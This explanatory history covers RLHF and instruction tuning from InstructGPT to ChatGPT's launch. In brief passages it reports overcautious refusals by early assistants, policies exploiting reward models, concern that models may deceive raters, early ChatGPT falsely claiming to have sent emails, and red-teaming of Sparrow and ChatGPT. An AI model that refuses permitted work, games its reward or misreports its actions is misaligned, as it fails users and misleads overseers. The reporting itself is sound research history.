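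If the policy is now 1,000 times as likely as the supervised model to write the answer that scored 1.2, the penalty is 0.02 times the natural logarithm of 1,000 (about 6.9), or 0.14, and the answer's reward is 1.06. That deduction is small for such a large change, but the penalty adds up over tokens. If the answer is 100 tokens long and the policy has made each token 1.65 times as likely, the penalty is 1 point and the reward falls to 0.2. The answer that scored 0.2 would earn the same reward if the policy had not changed its probability.

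John Schulman, who helped with the reinforcement learning, told TalkRL that without safeguards a policy will eventually find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. He said this is worse than the errors any model makes on unfamiliar inputs, because the training actively searches for such answers. When Ouyang and colleagues tried different values of $\beta$, people liked the answers best at around 0.01 to 0.02, and much less at 2 or with no penalty.

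### The alignment tax

The first policies did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, a loss Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They worried that if alignment makes models less capable, developers who need a capable model will have a reason to choose an unaligned one. Their remedy was the pretraining mix. They call the models trained without it PPO and those trained with it PPO-ptx, and in the paper "InstructGPT" normally means PPO-ptx.

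The results below are for the 175B models. SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about passages of text, and the translation test is French to English. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
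| Translation, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With examples in the prompt, mixing in pretraining data recovered all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and most of that lost on DROP and translation. Without examples, it helped less, and barely at all on DROP. But SFT alone had already lowered the zero-shot DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8, so part of the lost performance comes from fine-tuning on the kinds of tasks customers submitted and has little to do with reinforcement learning.

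Ouyang and colleagues also tested a simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3B model. They measured the penalty against GPT-3 itself and raised it to as much as 100 times the usual weight. The test scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty was probably not enough because it applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts don't use. The pretraining mix covers a much wider range of text, but it doubled the training time. Labelers liked the resulting answers about as much as before.

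This training took far less compute than pretraining GPT-3, which required 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Training the 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or about 0.1% as much as GPT-3's pretraining, and the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60, or 1.6%. These figures exclude the labelers' work, but Ouyang and colleagues say that collecting the data also cost only a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3.

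### Results against GPT-3

Labelers preferred answers from the 175B InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt that encouraged it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt, and the team used the one that led to the highest reward model scores. In the most famous result, labelers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3B parameters, to those from the 175B GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

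Most of the test prompts came from people who were using early instruction-following models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. When the team switched to prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the results didn't change much, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. The team also hired labelers who had produced none of the training data and hadn't taken the screening test. These new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers.

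Labelers also checked answers for specific faults. InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the right task and respect explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing an article, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The evidence on truthfulness in general is weaker than the paper's first version suggested. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In the introduction to the first version, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to these questions about twice as often as GPT-3. But human ratings showed only what they called "small but significant improvements", and in the acknowledgments they thanked two outside researchers for pointing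 out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. They changed "about twice as often" to "more often" in the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2022.

To test toxicity, the team had the models complete the beginnings of sentences, many of them rude. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic completions than GPT-3. It had no advantage without that instruction, and when told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. By the automatic scores, the 175B SFT model did about as well as InstructGPT when told to be respectful, with an average toxicity of 0.199 against 0.196. It was also less toxic than both InstructGPT and GPT-3 when told to be offensive. But labelers liked its completions least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or broken.

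InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 in tests that used pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as one that calls a mechanic "he" and another that calls the mechanic "she". An unbiased model should assign both sentences the same probability. InstructGPT scored worse when told to be respectful, because the instruction made it favor one sentence over the other more strongly, whether or not that sentence matched a stereotype.

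InstructGPT's tendency to follow instructions also caused problems. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced more questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical advice. This was roughly what it had been trained to do, because the labelers had put helpfulness first when they produced the training data.

Other faults can also be traced to the training. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed several possible factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. The labelers may have come to favor hedged answers in general, and the reward model learned to do the same. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model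 offered several theories, probably because few training prompts contained a false assumption. Lowe told Arize that the danger is more general, because the training optimizes for "producing outputs that sound good to humans" and a more capable model might find deceptive ways to do that.

InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although its training data contained very little of either. It wasn't reliable, and when asked in Swedish for a story about a frog, it wrote one in English but kept calling the frog by its Swedish name, "groda". Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, reports that Ouyang didn't know whether to credit the training method for this ability. He suspected it came from the diversity of customers' prompts, in which case SFT on the same prompts might also have produced it.

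### What the 1.3B result shows

Many people took the 1.3B result as a measure of what RLHF can do. Schulman told TalkRL that the trained model was about as good as a model a hundred times bigger. Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a 100-fold increase in size. Andresen presents the result as a reason to spend money on human feedback before spending it on larger models.

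The result supports spending on human data. But InstructGPT had learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, and GPT-3 from neither, so we can't tell which kind of data made the difference. A 1.3B model that had only imitated the demonstrations would also have had an advantage over GPT-3, because it would at least have tried to answer. At 175B, giving GPT-3 a good few-shot prompt reduced InstructGPT's win rate over it from 85% to 71% without any further training. Much of the apparent difference in quality came from whether the model treated the prompt as a request.

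Although labelers preferred the small model, it wasn't better in every way. On TruthfulQA, the 1.3B InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved. The pretraining mix may be responsible. By the automatic scores, which overstated the PPO models' truthfulness, 31% of the 1.3B GPT-3's answers were true, compared with 55% for PPO without the mix and 30% for PPO with it. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the mix can bring back undesirable behavior from the pretraining data, and web text contains many popular misconceptions.

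Measuring what RLHF added to imitation requires comparing PPO with SFT at the same size. In the first version of the paper, labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to the 175B model trained with SFT alone 73.4% of the time. The paper calls the SFT model "our baseline", which could be taken to mean GPT-3, but the methods section makes clear which model it is. The team chose this baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range. The reward model's formula also predicts a win rate of about 73% for a gap of one point, as in the example above. The paper's main chart uses the same baseline for every model, and PPO is above SFT at all three sizes.

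InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the SFT baseline is a substantial improvement, but better demonstrations made about as much difference. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on the academic tasks from FLAN and T0, with roughly 900,000 examples from each. Against the same baseline, the FLAN version won only 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%, even though the baseline was trained on just some 13,000 demonstrations of the kinds of things customers wanted. The paper describes the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than SFT, which understates a gap nearly as large as the one between SFT and InstructGPT.

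The 73% figure probably overstates what RLHF adds to good imitation, because the two models were trained on different data. The reward model learned from more than twice as many prompts as the SFT model, with at least four ranked answers to each. Customers wrote 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of those used for PPO, but only 11% of the SFT prompts, and the team also tested the models on customers' prompts. The SFT model learned mainly from tasks that labelers invented, many of them variations on the same instruction with answers a few words long. Labelers never wrote demonstrations for the 26,584 customer prompts in the reward model's data, so nobody knows how well a model trained to imitate such demonstrations would have done.

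The judges could also have favored InstructGPT, because most were labelers whose preferences had trained the reward model. The held-out labelers' judgments make it unlikely that the policy had merely learned a few individuals' tastes, but those labelers came from the same two companies. None of the judges were the customers who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what those customers wanted.

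Length may also have influenced the win rates. Schulman told TalkRL that people often prefer longer answers, and that a model becomes wordy unless the instructions to raters discourage it. OpenAI's instructions did tell labelers to mark down rambling. But Ouyang and colleagues don't report win rates adjusted for length, although the team had made that adjustment for summaries.

Even a fair win over SFT wouldn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, because RLHF adds both the comparison data and a particular way of using it. In WebGPT, picking the best of 64 answers had worked better than PPO. The InstructGPT paper has no such test, though Ouyang and colleagues suggest that others try imitation on a subset of the comparison data, for example by training only on the answers people ranked highest. OpenAI was already using something similar. According to a footnote in its announcement,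 the InstructGPT models it offered to customers came from the same human feedback but a "slightly different training method".

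## What OpenAI shipped and what other laboratories built during 2022

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI announced that "InstructGPT models" were now the default on its API, and explained how it had trained InstructGPT with demonstrations, comparisons and PPO. The models customers were now using had not been trained with RLHF, although most readers concluded that they had. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained them with a "slightly different" method, which it promised to describe in a later publication, but it gave no reason for using that method.

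Late in 2022, OpenAI explained in an online list called the model index for researchers that it had trained the earlier deployed models with FeedME, a supervised method, not reinforcement learning. The first model in the series trained with PPO was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT.

| Model | Available from | Built on | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
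| davinci | 2020 | GPT-3 itself | None |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 2021 | davinci | SFT on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | davinci | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | code-davinci-002, perhaps by way of text-davinci-002 | RLHF with PPO |

The third column matters as much as the fourth. OpenAI had trained code-davinci-002 on a mixture of ordinary text and computer code, and the index calls the models built on it GPT-3.5. OpenAI had not used that name in public before, so customers who noticed that 002 was much better than 001 had no way of knowing that it had a different base model. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), an early attempt to reconstruct the history of these models, attributes much of 002's ability to reason step by step to the code, since 001 was poor at this despite its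 instruction tuning. The article describes this evidence as only a correlation. But reinforcement learning can't explain the improvement from 001 to 002, because neither model was trained with it.

### How FeedME works

FeedME stands for "feedback made easy". OpenAI published only a short description, which comes down to five steps:

1. People write demonstrations, as for any supervised model.
2. Models that OpenAI has already trained write answers to prompts.
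3. Labelers rate the overall quality of each answer on a scale from 1 to 7.
4. OpenAI throws away every answer that scores below 7.
5. SFT raises the probability of the demonstrations and the remaining answers, token by token.

The last step is imitation, and on that view FeedME is SFT with a better supply of examples.

Others call it a simple form of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, the policy writes an answer, receives a reward $r$, and changes its weights in proportion to

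$$r \times \nabla \log p(\text{answer})$$

where $\nabla \log p(\text{answer})$ is the change to the weights that raises the answer's log probability fastest. Now let the reward be 1 for an answer rated 7 and 0 for anything else. Answers rated 6 or lower then have no effect, and each answer rated 7 produces exactly the update that SFT would make. If the current model wrote the answers, the two procedures are the same.

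They differ when the training isn't on-policy, because the answers are old or come from other models. FeedME also doesn't penalize bad answers. It discards an answer rated 1 just as it discards one rated 6.

Whether FeedME can go beyond imitating good answers depends on repetition. Suppose a model is equally likely to write answer A or answer B, and labelers give A a 7 in 90% of cases and B in 45%. After one round of filtering and perfect imitation, the model writes A twice as often as B. If the process repeats with newly generated answers, the ratio is 4 to 1 after the second round and 32 to 1 after the fifth, which looks like optimization. But if every labeler gives both answers a 7, the ratio never changes, even if everyone would prefer A in a direct comparison. OpenAI has described FeedME's ingredients but not how many rounds it ran, so whether to call it imitation or optimization is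 partly a matter of taste. It did use people's judgments of model answers, and it had no reward model for the policy to exploit.

### Blaming RLHF for text-davinci-002

In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published a widely read post, now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*, on the strangely narrow range of text-davinci-002's outputs. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model replied nearly every time that there is no one answer to this question, often giving more than 99% probability to each next token. The older davinci gave varied replies. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly but slightly preferred 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Even when the prompt said that the number came from a fair die, text-davinci-002 preferred the highest face.

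Lower randomness overall doesn't seem to explain 002's repeated answers, because they persisted when janus made the sampling more random. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities when it is above 1, to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon became nonsense, but until then it was still moving toward the same answer. Editing the reply halfway through often didn't change the ending either. After janus inserted a sentence about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the model worked it in and then finished with the same closing sentence as before, word for word.

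The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF", but several people with inside knowledge then told janus that OpenAI had not trained 002 with RLHF. The original explanation had seemed plausible because reinforcement learning rewards a policy for finding what scores well and repeating it. For months janus had talked to dozens of people about odd behavior "due to RLHF" in this model, and none had objected. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, dated 19 November, janus wrote that the footnote in OpenAI's announcement was the only public information on the method that had turned up.

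The observations were still valid, but they now showed that supervised training can also narrow a model's answers. They didn't rule out the same effect from RLHF. The post also described a policy that OpenAI had over-optimized for positive sentiment, and Paul Christiano remembered it steering every story toward a wedding party. The two causes might be connected. When asked who had written the answers rated 7, Jan Leike said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, FeedME may have passed on their tendencies. OpenAI hasn't said whether any had.

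The release of 003 made a comparison possible. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), written at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the original work, reports that the preference for 97 did not appear in 003. Across several prompts, no model was consistently the most certain of its next token. The post suggests that the KL penalty, which ordinary SFT lacks, may preserve variety. This would be more convincing if the penalty held the policy close to the base model, but in InstructGPT it held the policy close to the supervised model, which may already have lost much of its variety.

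A commenter who had used both models to write poetry thought the post was measuring the wrong thing. He found davinci's poems the most varied, 002's less so, and 003's the least, and said 003's all sounded like greeting cards. A model can give many possible next words a reasonable probability and still produce similar content every time, as with the wedding parties. The post's author agreed that this kind of sameness was hard to measure, and had tried comparing the meanings of whole outputs without getting usable results. Later experiments compared the diversity of outputs from supervised and RLHF models trained on known data.

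### Did OpenAI mislead its readers?

In February 2025 a writer on LessWrong, the forum where janus had posted, accused OpenAI of lying about its research for about ten months of 2022, from the announcement of InstructGPT until the model index came out. During that time OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for both the PPO models in its paper and the FeedME models that customers could use. The writer challenged readers to find one person who had understood the difference before the index was published.

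Another commenter replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model from the paper, and that individual researchers there had corrected the mistake when it came up. But he conceded that the mistake was easy to make without reading the documentation very carefully, and that the company as a whole had done little to clear it up.

It is fair to call OpenAI's description misleading, whatever the company intended. "Slightly different" is a strange way to describe leaving out reinforcement learning when the main text calls RLHF "our core technique". The footnote suggests OpenAI wasn't lying, since a company that wanted to hide the difference wouldn't have mentioned it, and the deployed models did use the same feedback data. But the description did practical harm, because for most of a year people who studied the best-known "RLHF model" were studying a supervised one.

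### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

With 003, customers could compare a FeedME model with a PPO model from the same family. OpenAI promised them by email that 003 would write better, handle more complex instructions and produce longer texts. The data company Scale AI tested some of these claims right away. It had an interest in the outcome, because it had supplied human feedback for 003 and ran the tests on a product it was selling.

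Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* (2022) compares 002 and 003 at sorting 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four solved examples in the prompt, 002 got 91.6% right and 003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. Without examples, 003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than 002's and about as good as 002's with examples, so a customer could now ask for this task without supplying any. 003 was also much better at writing poems that rhymed or kept to a meter, which 002 largely failed to do even when prompted to.

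003's outputs were also about 65% longer than 002's on identical prompts. When Scale AI asked for one-sentence summaries, 003 averaged 42 words and 002 averaged 23. Scale's reviewers thought the extra material usually helped but found the summaries wordy. People asked which model's answer they prefer are therefore also comparing a longer answer with a shorter one.

Academic tests found a clear gain on one kind of task and almost none on another. In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 specific requests about BBC articles of 1,000 to 1,200 words, such as a request for a timeline of everything in the article about Ford. Three people ranked five summaries for each request, four from OpenAI's models and one edited by a person. The team converted the ranks to scores from 1 to 5, where 5 means always ranked best.

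| Measure | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 2.34 | 3.24 |
| Includes the important information | 2.60 | 3.70 |
| Leaves out irrelevant information | 3.44 | 3.71 |
| Summaries with no factual error | 64% | 71% |

003 was ahead on all four qualities. Its largest lead was in including what mattered, which is easier in a longer summary and which correlated most closely with the overall ranking. But 003 was also slightly better at leaving out irrelevant material, so its lead was not just from padding. Earlier studies had found it hard to tell strong models apart on ordinary news summaries, where the request is only to summarize. Liu and colleagues argue that such a vague request has too many good answers.

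Results differed on tasks with one correct answer. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested six models on 21 datasets, with tasks such as finding names in a text or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They found text-davinci-003 about equal to text-davinci-002 on most of them and worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. On judging what laptop reviews said about particular features, 002 scored 86.4% and 003 scored 83.8% without examples. With three examples, 002 scored 85.4% and 003 scored 85.9%. The underlying code-davinci-002 scored 97% with three examples, but the team tested it on only 100 items.

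Ye and colleagues conclude that RLHF brings a model's answers closer to what people want to read but adds little to its understanding of a task. This seems to conflict with the large improvement Scale found on Yelp reviews when the prompt included no examples. The prompts may explain the difference, because Ye and colleagues tried many phrasings and kept the three that worked best for each dataset, while a customer usually writes only one. If 003's main advantage was that it depended less on the prompt's wording, careful prompting would hide that advantage.

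Any of these differences might also come from the training data rather than from PPO. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* concludes that most of the new behavior must come from RLHF, because RLHF was the most prominent difference between 002 and 003. But OpenAI warned in the model index that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so even models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. OpenAI released 003 more than half a year after 002, and may have collected more and better feedback in between. It hasn't published the training data for either model, or said whether 003 started from a FeedME model.

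Some developers who used the API every day thought the big improvement had come earlier, between davinci and text-davinci-002. They could usually get text-davinci-002 to attempt a task by telling it what to do, whereas davinci needed a carefully built prompt. If they are right, supervised training on a better base model had already produced most of the improvement that people later credited to RLHF.

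### Anthropic trains an assistant without demonstrations

While OpenAI's customers were using supervised models, Anthropic was building an assistant that relied more on reinforcement learning than InstructGPT did. Bai, Jones and colleagues described it in April 2022 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters, which gave two replies at each turn. In conversations meant to measure helpfulness, workers picked the better reply. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because it wanted a variety of views. It collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

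Anthropic began training this model with context distillation instead of demonstrations written for it to copy. It took the prompt of invented conversations from its earlier work and trained the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. The rest of the training was preference modeling and PPO. For about five weeks, the team also retrained the models roughly weekly and gave the new versions to the workers, so that fresh comparisons covered the kind of answers the policy was now giving. Christiano and colleagues had needed fresh comparisons for the same reason.

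Workers clearly preferred the models trained with RLHF to the context-distilled ones, and they preferred the best RLHF models' replies to those of professional writers slightly more than half the time. The alignment tax depended on model size. Small models did worse on standard academic tests after RLHF, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and did about as well as before when it contained some. Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF could be combined with training for skills such as writing Python code.

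Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A model that refuses everything is harmless but useless, and early versions recommended professional help in response to anything remotely sensitive. This was partly because Anthropic had workers mark the more harmful of two replies, so the model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a very good reply to a harmful request.

Bai and colleagues showed that an assistant can do without demonstrations. They didn't establish how good an assistant could be made with demonstrations alone, because they compared their models with prompted ones and not with a model trained on a similar amount of carefully written demonstrations. Anthropic published its preference data, which gave outside researchers one of their first large datasets of this kind for dialogue, but it didn't release the assistant in 2022.

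### DeepMind asks for evidence and writes rules

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, turned to human feedback because people can't easily tell whether a fluent answer is true. In March 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, presented GopherCite, a system based on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. GopherCite looked up documents with Google Search and supported each answer with an exact quotation so readers could check it.

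The training began much like FeedME. Gopher was given a prompt with a few examples and produced answers with quotations, people rated them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the answers that raters had found plausible and supported. The team then collected comparisons, trained a reward model, and used it for reinforcement learning and to choose the best of many sampled answers. Raters judged the answers good 80% of the time on a set of factual questions from Google users and 67% of the time on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five". When the system could decline the one-third of questions whose answers had the lowest reward scores, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

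However, a quotation can support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's advertising. The quotation did support the claim, which is what the raters had been asked to judge.

In September, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, by Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, introduced Sparrow, a dialogue system built on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The team wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. Some participants compared replies for overall quality. Others tried to make the system break a specific rule, then judged whether it had. The team trained a preference model on the comparisons and a separate rule model on the violation judgements, then used both models' scores in reinforcement learning.

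Glaese and colleagues used rules because a question such as "Did the system give a threat here?" is easier to answer than "Is this reply good?" and shows exactly where a model fails. The rules also let the developers decide openly what counts as harm, whereas Anthropic left that to its workers. When people tried to trick Sparrow, it broke a rule 8% of the time, about a third as often as Chinchilla with only a prompt. Its evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time. But following the rules did not remove social biases that no single conversation reveals, such as a tendency to link certain jobs with men. DeepMind treated Sparrow as research and did not release it.

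### Google, Meta and BigScience stay with imitation

Other groups extended instruction tuning in 2022. In October, Chung, Hou and colleagues at Google published *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, which built on the approach Wei and colleagues had introduced with FLAN. The Google team fine-tuned PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on 1,836 tasks. The result, Flan-PaLM, scored 9.4 percentage points higher than PaLM on average across their tests.

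"Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models" recommended instruction fine-tuning because it took well under 1% of the compute used for pretraining and worked on models of different sizes and designs. Most of the gain came from the first 282 tasks. The paper suggests this may be because the training mainly teaches a model to express what it already knows, which resembles OpenAI's remark about "unlocking" abilities. The mix of tasks still mattered. Fine-tuning without any worked-out reasoning made the model worse at step-by-step reasoning, and adding just nine datasets of such reasoning fixed this.

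Chung and colleagues also tested open-ended requests, which the original FLAN had not been designed for. On 190 of them, raters preferred Flan-PaLM's answers to PaLM's 79% of the time. PaLM often continued the question or kept writing after it had answered. Flan-PaLM, which was trained without human comparisons, had a win rate over PaLM close to that of the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3, although the prompts and raters were different.

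Meta's main instruction-tuned model of the year, OPT-IML, came out in December. Iyer, Lin and colleagues made it by fine-tuning OPT, Meta's openly available counterpart to GPT-3, on about 2,000 tasks. They wanted to learn which choices in instruction tuning matter, such as how to balance the tasks and whether to include solved examples. They tested separately how well the models handled new questions, new tasks and new kinds of task. This work required large collections of tasks with known answers, which academic datasets already supplied.

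BigScience, the open research collaboration behind T0, had trained BLOOM, a base model with 176 billion parameters, on text in 46 human languages. In November, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues reported in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* that fine-tuning the model on many tasks in English alone also made it better at following instructions in other languages it had seen during pretraining. InstructGPT had shown the same kind of transfer, but BigScience got it from supervised training alone. It released the models for anyone to use.

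## ChatGPT from November 2022: training, reception and how much RLHF explains

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, a web page where anyone with an account could talk to a model. Two months later it was probably the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and RLHF had become famous too. Besides being trained with RLHF, ChatGPT had a better base model than GPT-3, had learned from conversations, was free, and could be used by people who had never heard of a prompt. OpenAI published no experiment that separates these effects, so the debate over how much RLHF contributed relies on indirect evidence.

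### From web browsing to conversation

John Schulman told Patel that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a system that answered questions with the help of a browser. His team decided to make the next version conversational because people usually have follow-up questions, and the model should sometimes ask a clarifying question before answering. They built it on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, and soon noticed that it was good at helping with code. It could also browse the web, but it could already answer so much from its training that browsing was not the interesting part.

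According to Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), written for Fortune, one team wanted to use reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 do what users asked. The team thought a chatbot would suit the method because people's side of the dialogue would provide constant feedback. Kahn's account is compatible with Schulman's, but it presents chat as a way to apply reinforcement learning, while Schulman's presents chat as the goal.

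Chat was a side project for much of 2022. OpenAI focused its reinforcement learning mainly on the instruction-following models because it sold those. When GPT-4 finished training in August, the company fine-tuned it to follow instructions too. The results were sometimes amazing, and according to Schulman people "forgot about chat for a little while". The new models also made a lot of things up and occasionally produced what he calls "pretty unhinged outputs". The chat project continued, and the team eventually combined the instruction data with the chat data. The chat models were easier to use and were better at recognizing what they couldn't do.

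Schulman thinks this was partly because the labelers had an easier job. An instruction-following model was supposed to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which he says was confusing for both the model and the labeler. If the prompt is the first half of an advertisement, for example, a labeler might reasonably want the model to finish it, improve it or comment on it. But most people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Schulman says this gave the chat model "a much more coherent personality". Clearer expectations should improve demonstrations as well as comparisons, so they would also have helped a model that learned by imitation alone.

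### Training on dialogue

In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. For the SFT step, what it called AI trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could draw on model-written replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT dataset converted into dialogue, presumably by treating each prompt as a user's message and each answer as the assistant's reply.

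To collect comparisons, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them. For example, a trainer using the model to plan a dinner might mention early on that one guest is vegetarian. If OpenAI picks a much later message, the trainer can rank an alternative that takes this into account above one that suggests roast beef. Labelers have little opportunity to reward the use of earlier parts of a conversation when they see only single questions and answers.

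OpenAI trained reward models on the rankings, optimized the policy against them with PPO, and repeated the process several times. Like Anthropic's weekly retraining, this kept the comparisons up to date with the policy.

The first step wasn't pure imitation of people either. A trainer who accepts a suggested reply, or changes one sentence of it, produces a demonstration that the model mostly wrote and a person approved, much like the model answers used in FeedME.

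OpenAI's post credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but included no measurements. It didn't disclose the size of the model or the amount of data, or show how a version with only the SFT step would have performed. The post compared one ChatGPT answer with InstructGPT's. Asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described an imaginary visit. InstructGPT was also trained with human feedback, so the improvement presumably came from something else, such as the dialogue data or a better base model.

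A few of ChatGPT's habits can be traced more directly to its raters' preferences. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), a set of interviews in MIT Technology Review, Jan Leike said that nobody had deliberately put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI". It emerged in training because raters ranked such answers highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the raters had a list of criteria such as truthfulness, but also began to prefer answers that followed what they considered good practice, like not pretending to be something you're not. She said the model "automatically learned refusal behavior" from the same preferences.

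Imitation also seems to have stopped the model from claiming to have sent an email or called a taxi for the user, as early versions did. Schulman told Patel that his team collected about 30 examples in which the model explained that it couldn't do this. These were enough, even mixed in with all the other data, and the model also stopped claiming abilities that the examples didn't mention. Schulman doesn't say exactly how the team used the examples, but they sound like ordinary demonstrations.

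Neither method solved ChatGPT's best-known fault, which was that it stated false things convincingly. OpenAI gave three reasons:

- Reinforcement learning had no source of truth. The reward depended on what people approved of, and they could be wrong.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.
- SFT misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows and the demonstration reflects what its writer knows.

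The third reason is that the right answer to demonstrate depends on which facts the model has learned, and even careful trainers can't see that. If a trainer writes down the date of an obscure battle and the model hasn't learned it, the example trains the model to state a date anyway. A trainer who doesn't know the date and writes "I'm not sure" trains a model that has learned it to withhold it.

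OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases. It attributed this to over-optimization and to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. These flaws came from training on preferences, but they didn't stop people from liking the product.

### A launch with low expectations

The team considered ChatGPT a risky bet, according to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). They saw chatbots as a backwater of machine learning with no successful precedents. Meta had just taken its model Galactica offline after it generated false research. Some at OpenAI wanted to wait for GPT-4 and launch something more polished.

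People at OpenAI remember the early tests differently. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that testers hadn't taken to the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped, because they didn't know what to talk to it about. The company then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data and returned to the general one almost as a last resort. Brockman summed up his view at the time as "I don't know if this is going to work." But Schulman told Heaven that the testers had positive impressions, and Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, said the private test had made the team confident that people might really enjoy it. The three may be describing different stages of the testing, which went on for months.

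OpenAI didn't think it was taking a new kind of risk. Schulman's main worry was that the model made things up, but InstructGPT and other language models were already available and did the same. He thought ChatGPT would be ready to release if it was better than those models. In what he called "our limited evaluations", it seemed a bit more factual and a bit safer. OpenAI also had staff and outside groups try to make the model misbehave, and GPT-3.5 also produced the bad outputs they found.

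Many OpenAI employees didn't notice the launch. Some of the others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report in The Atlantic that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in January that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

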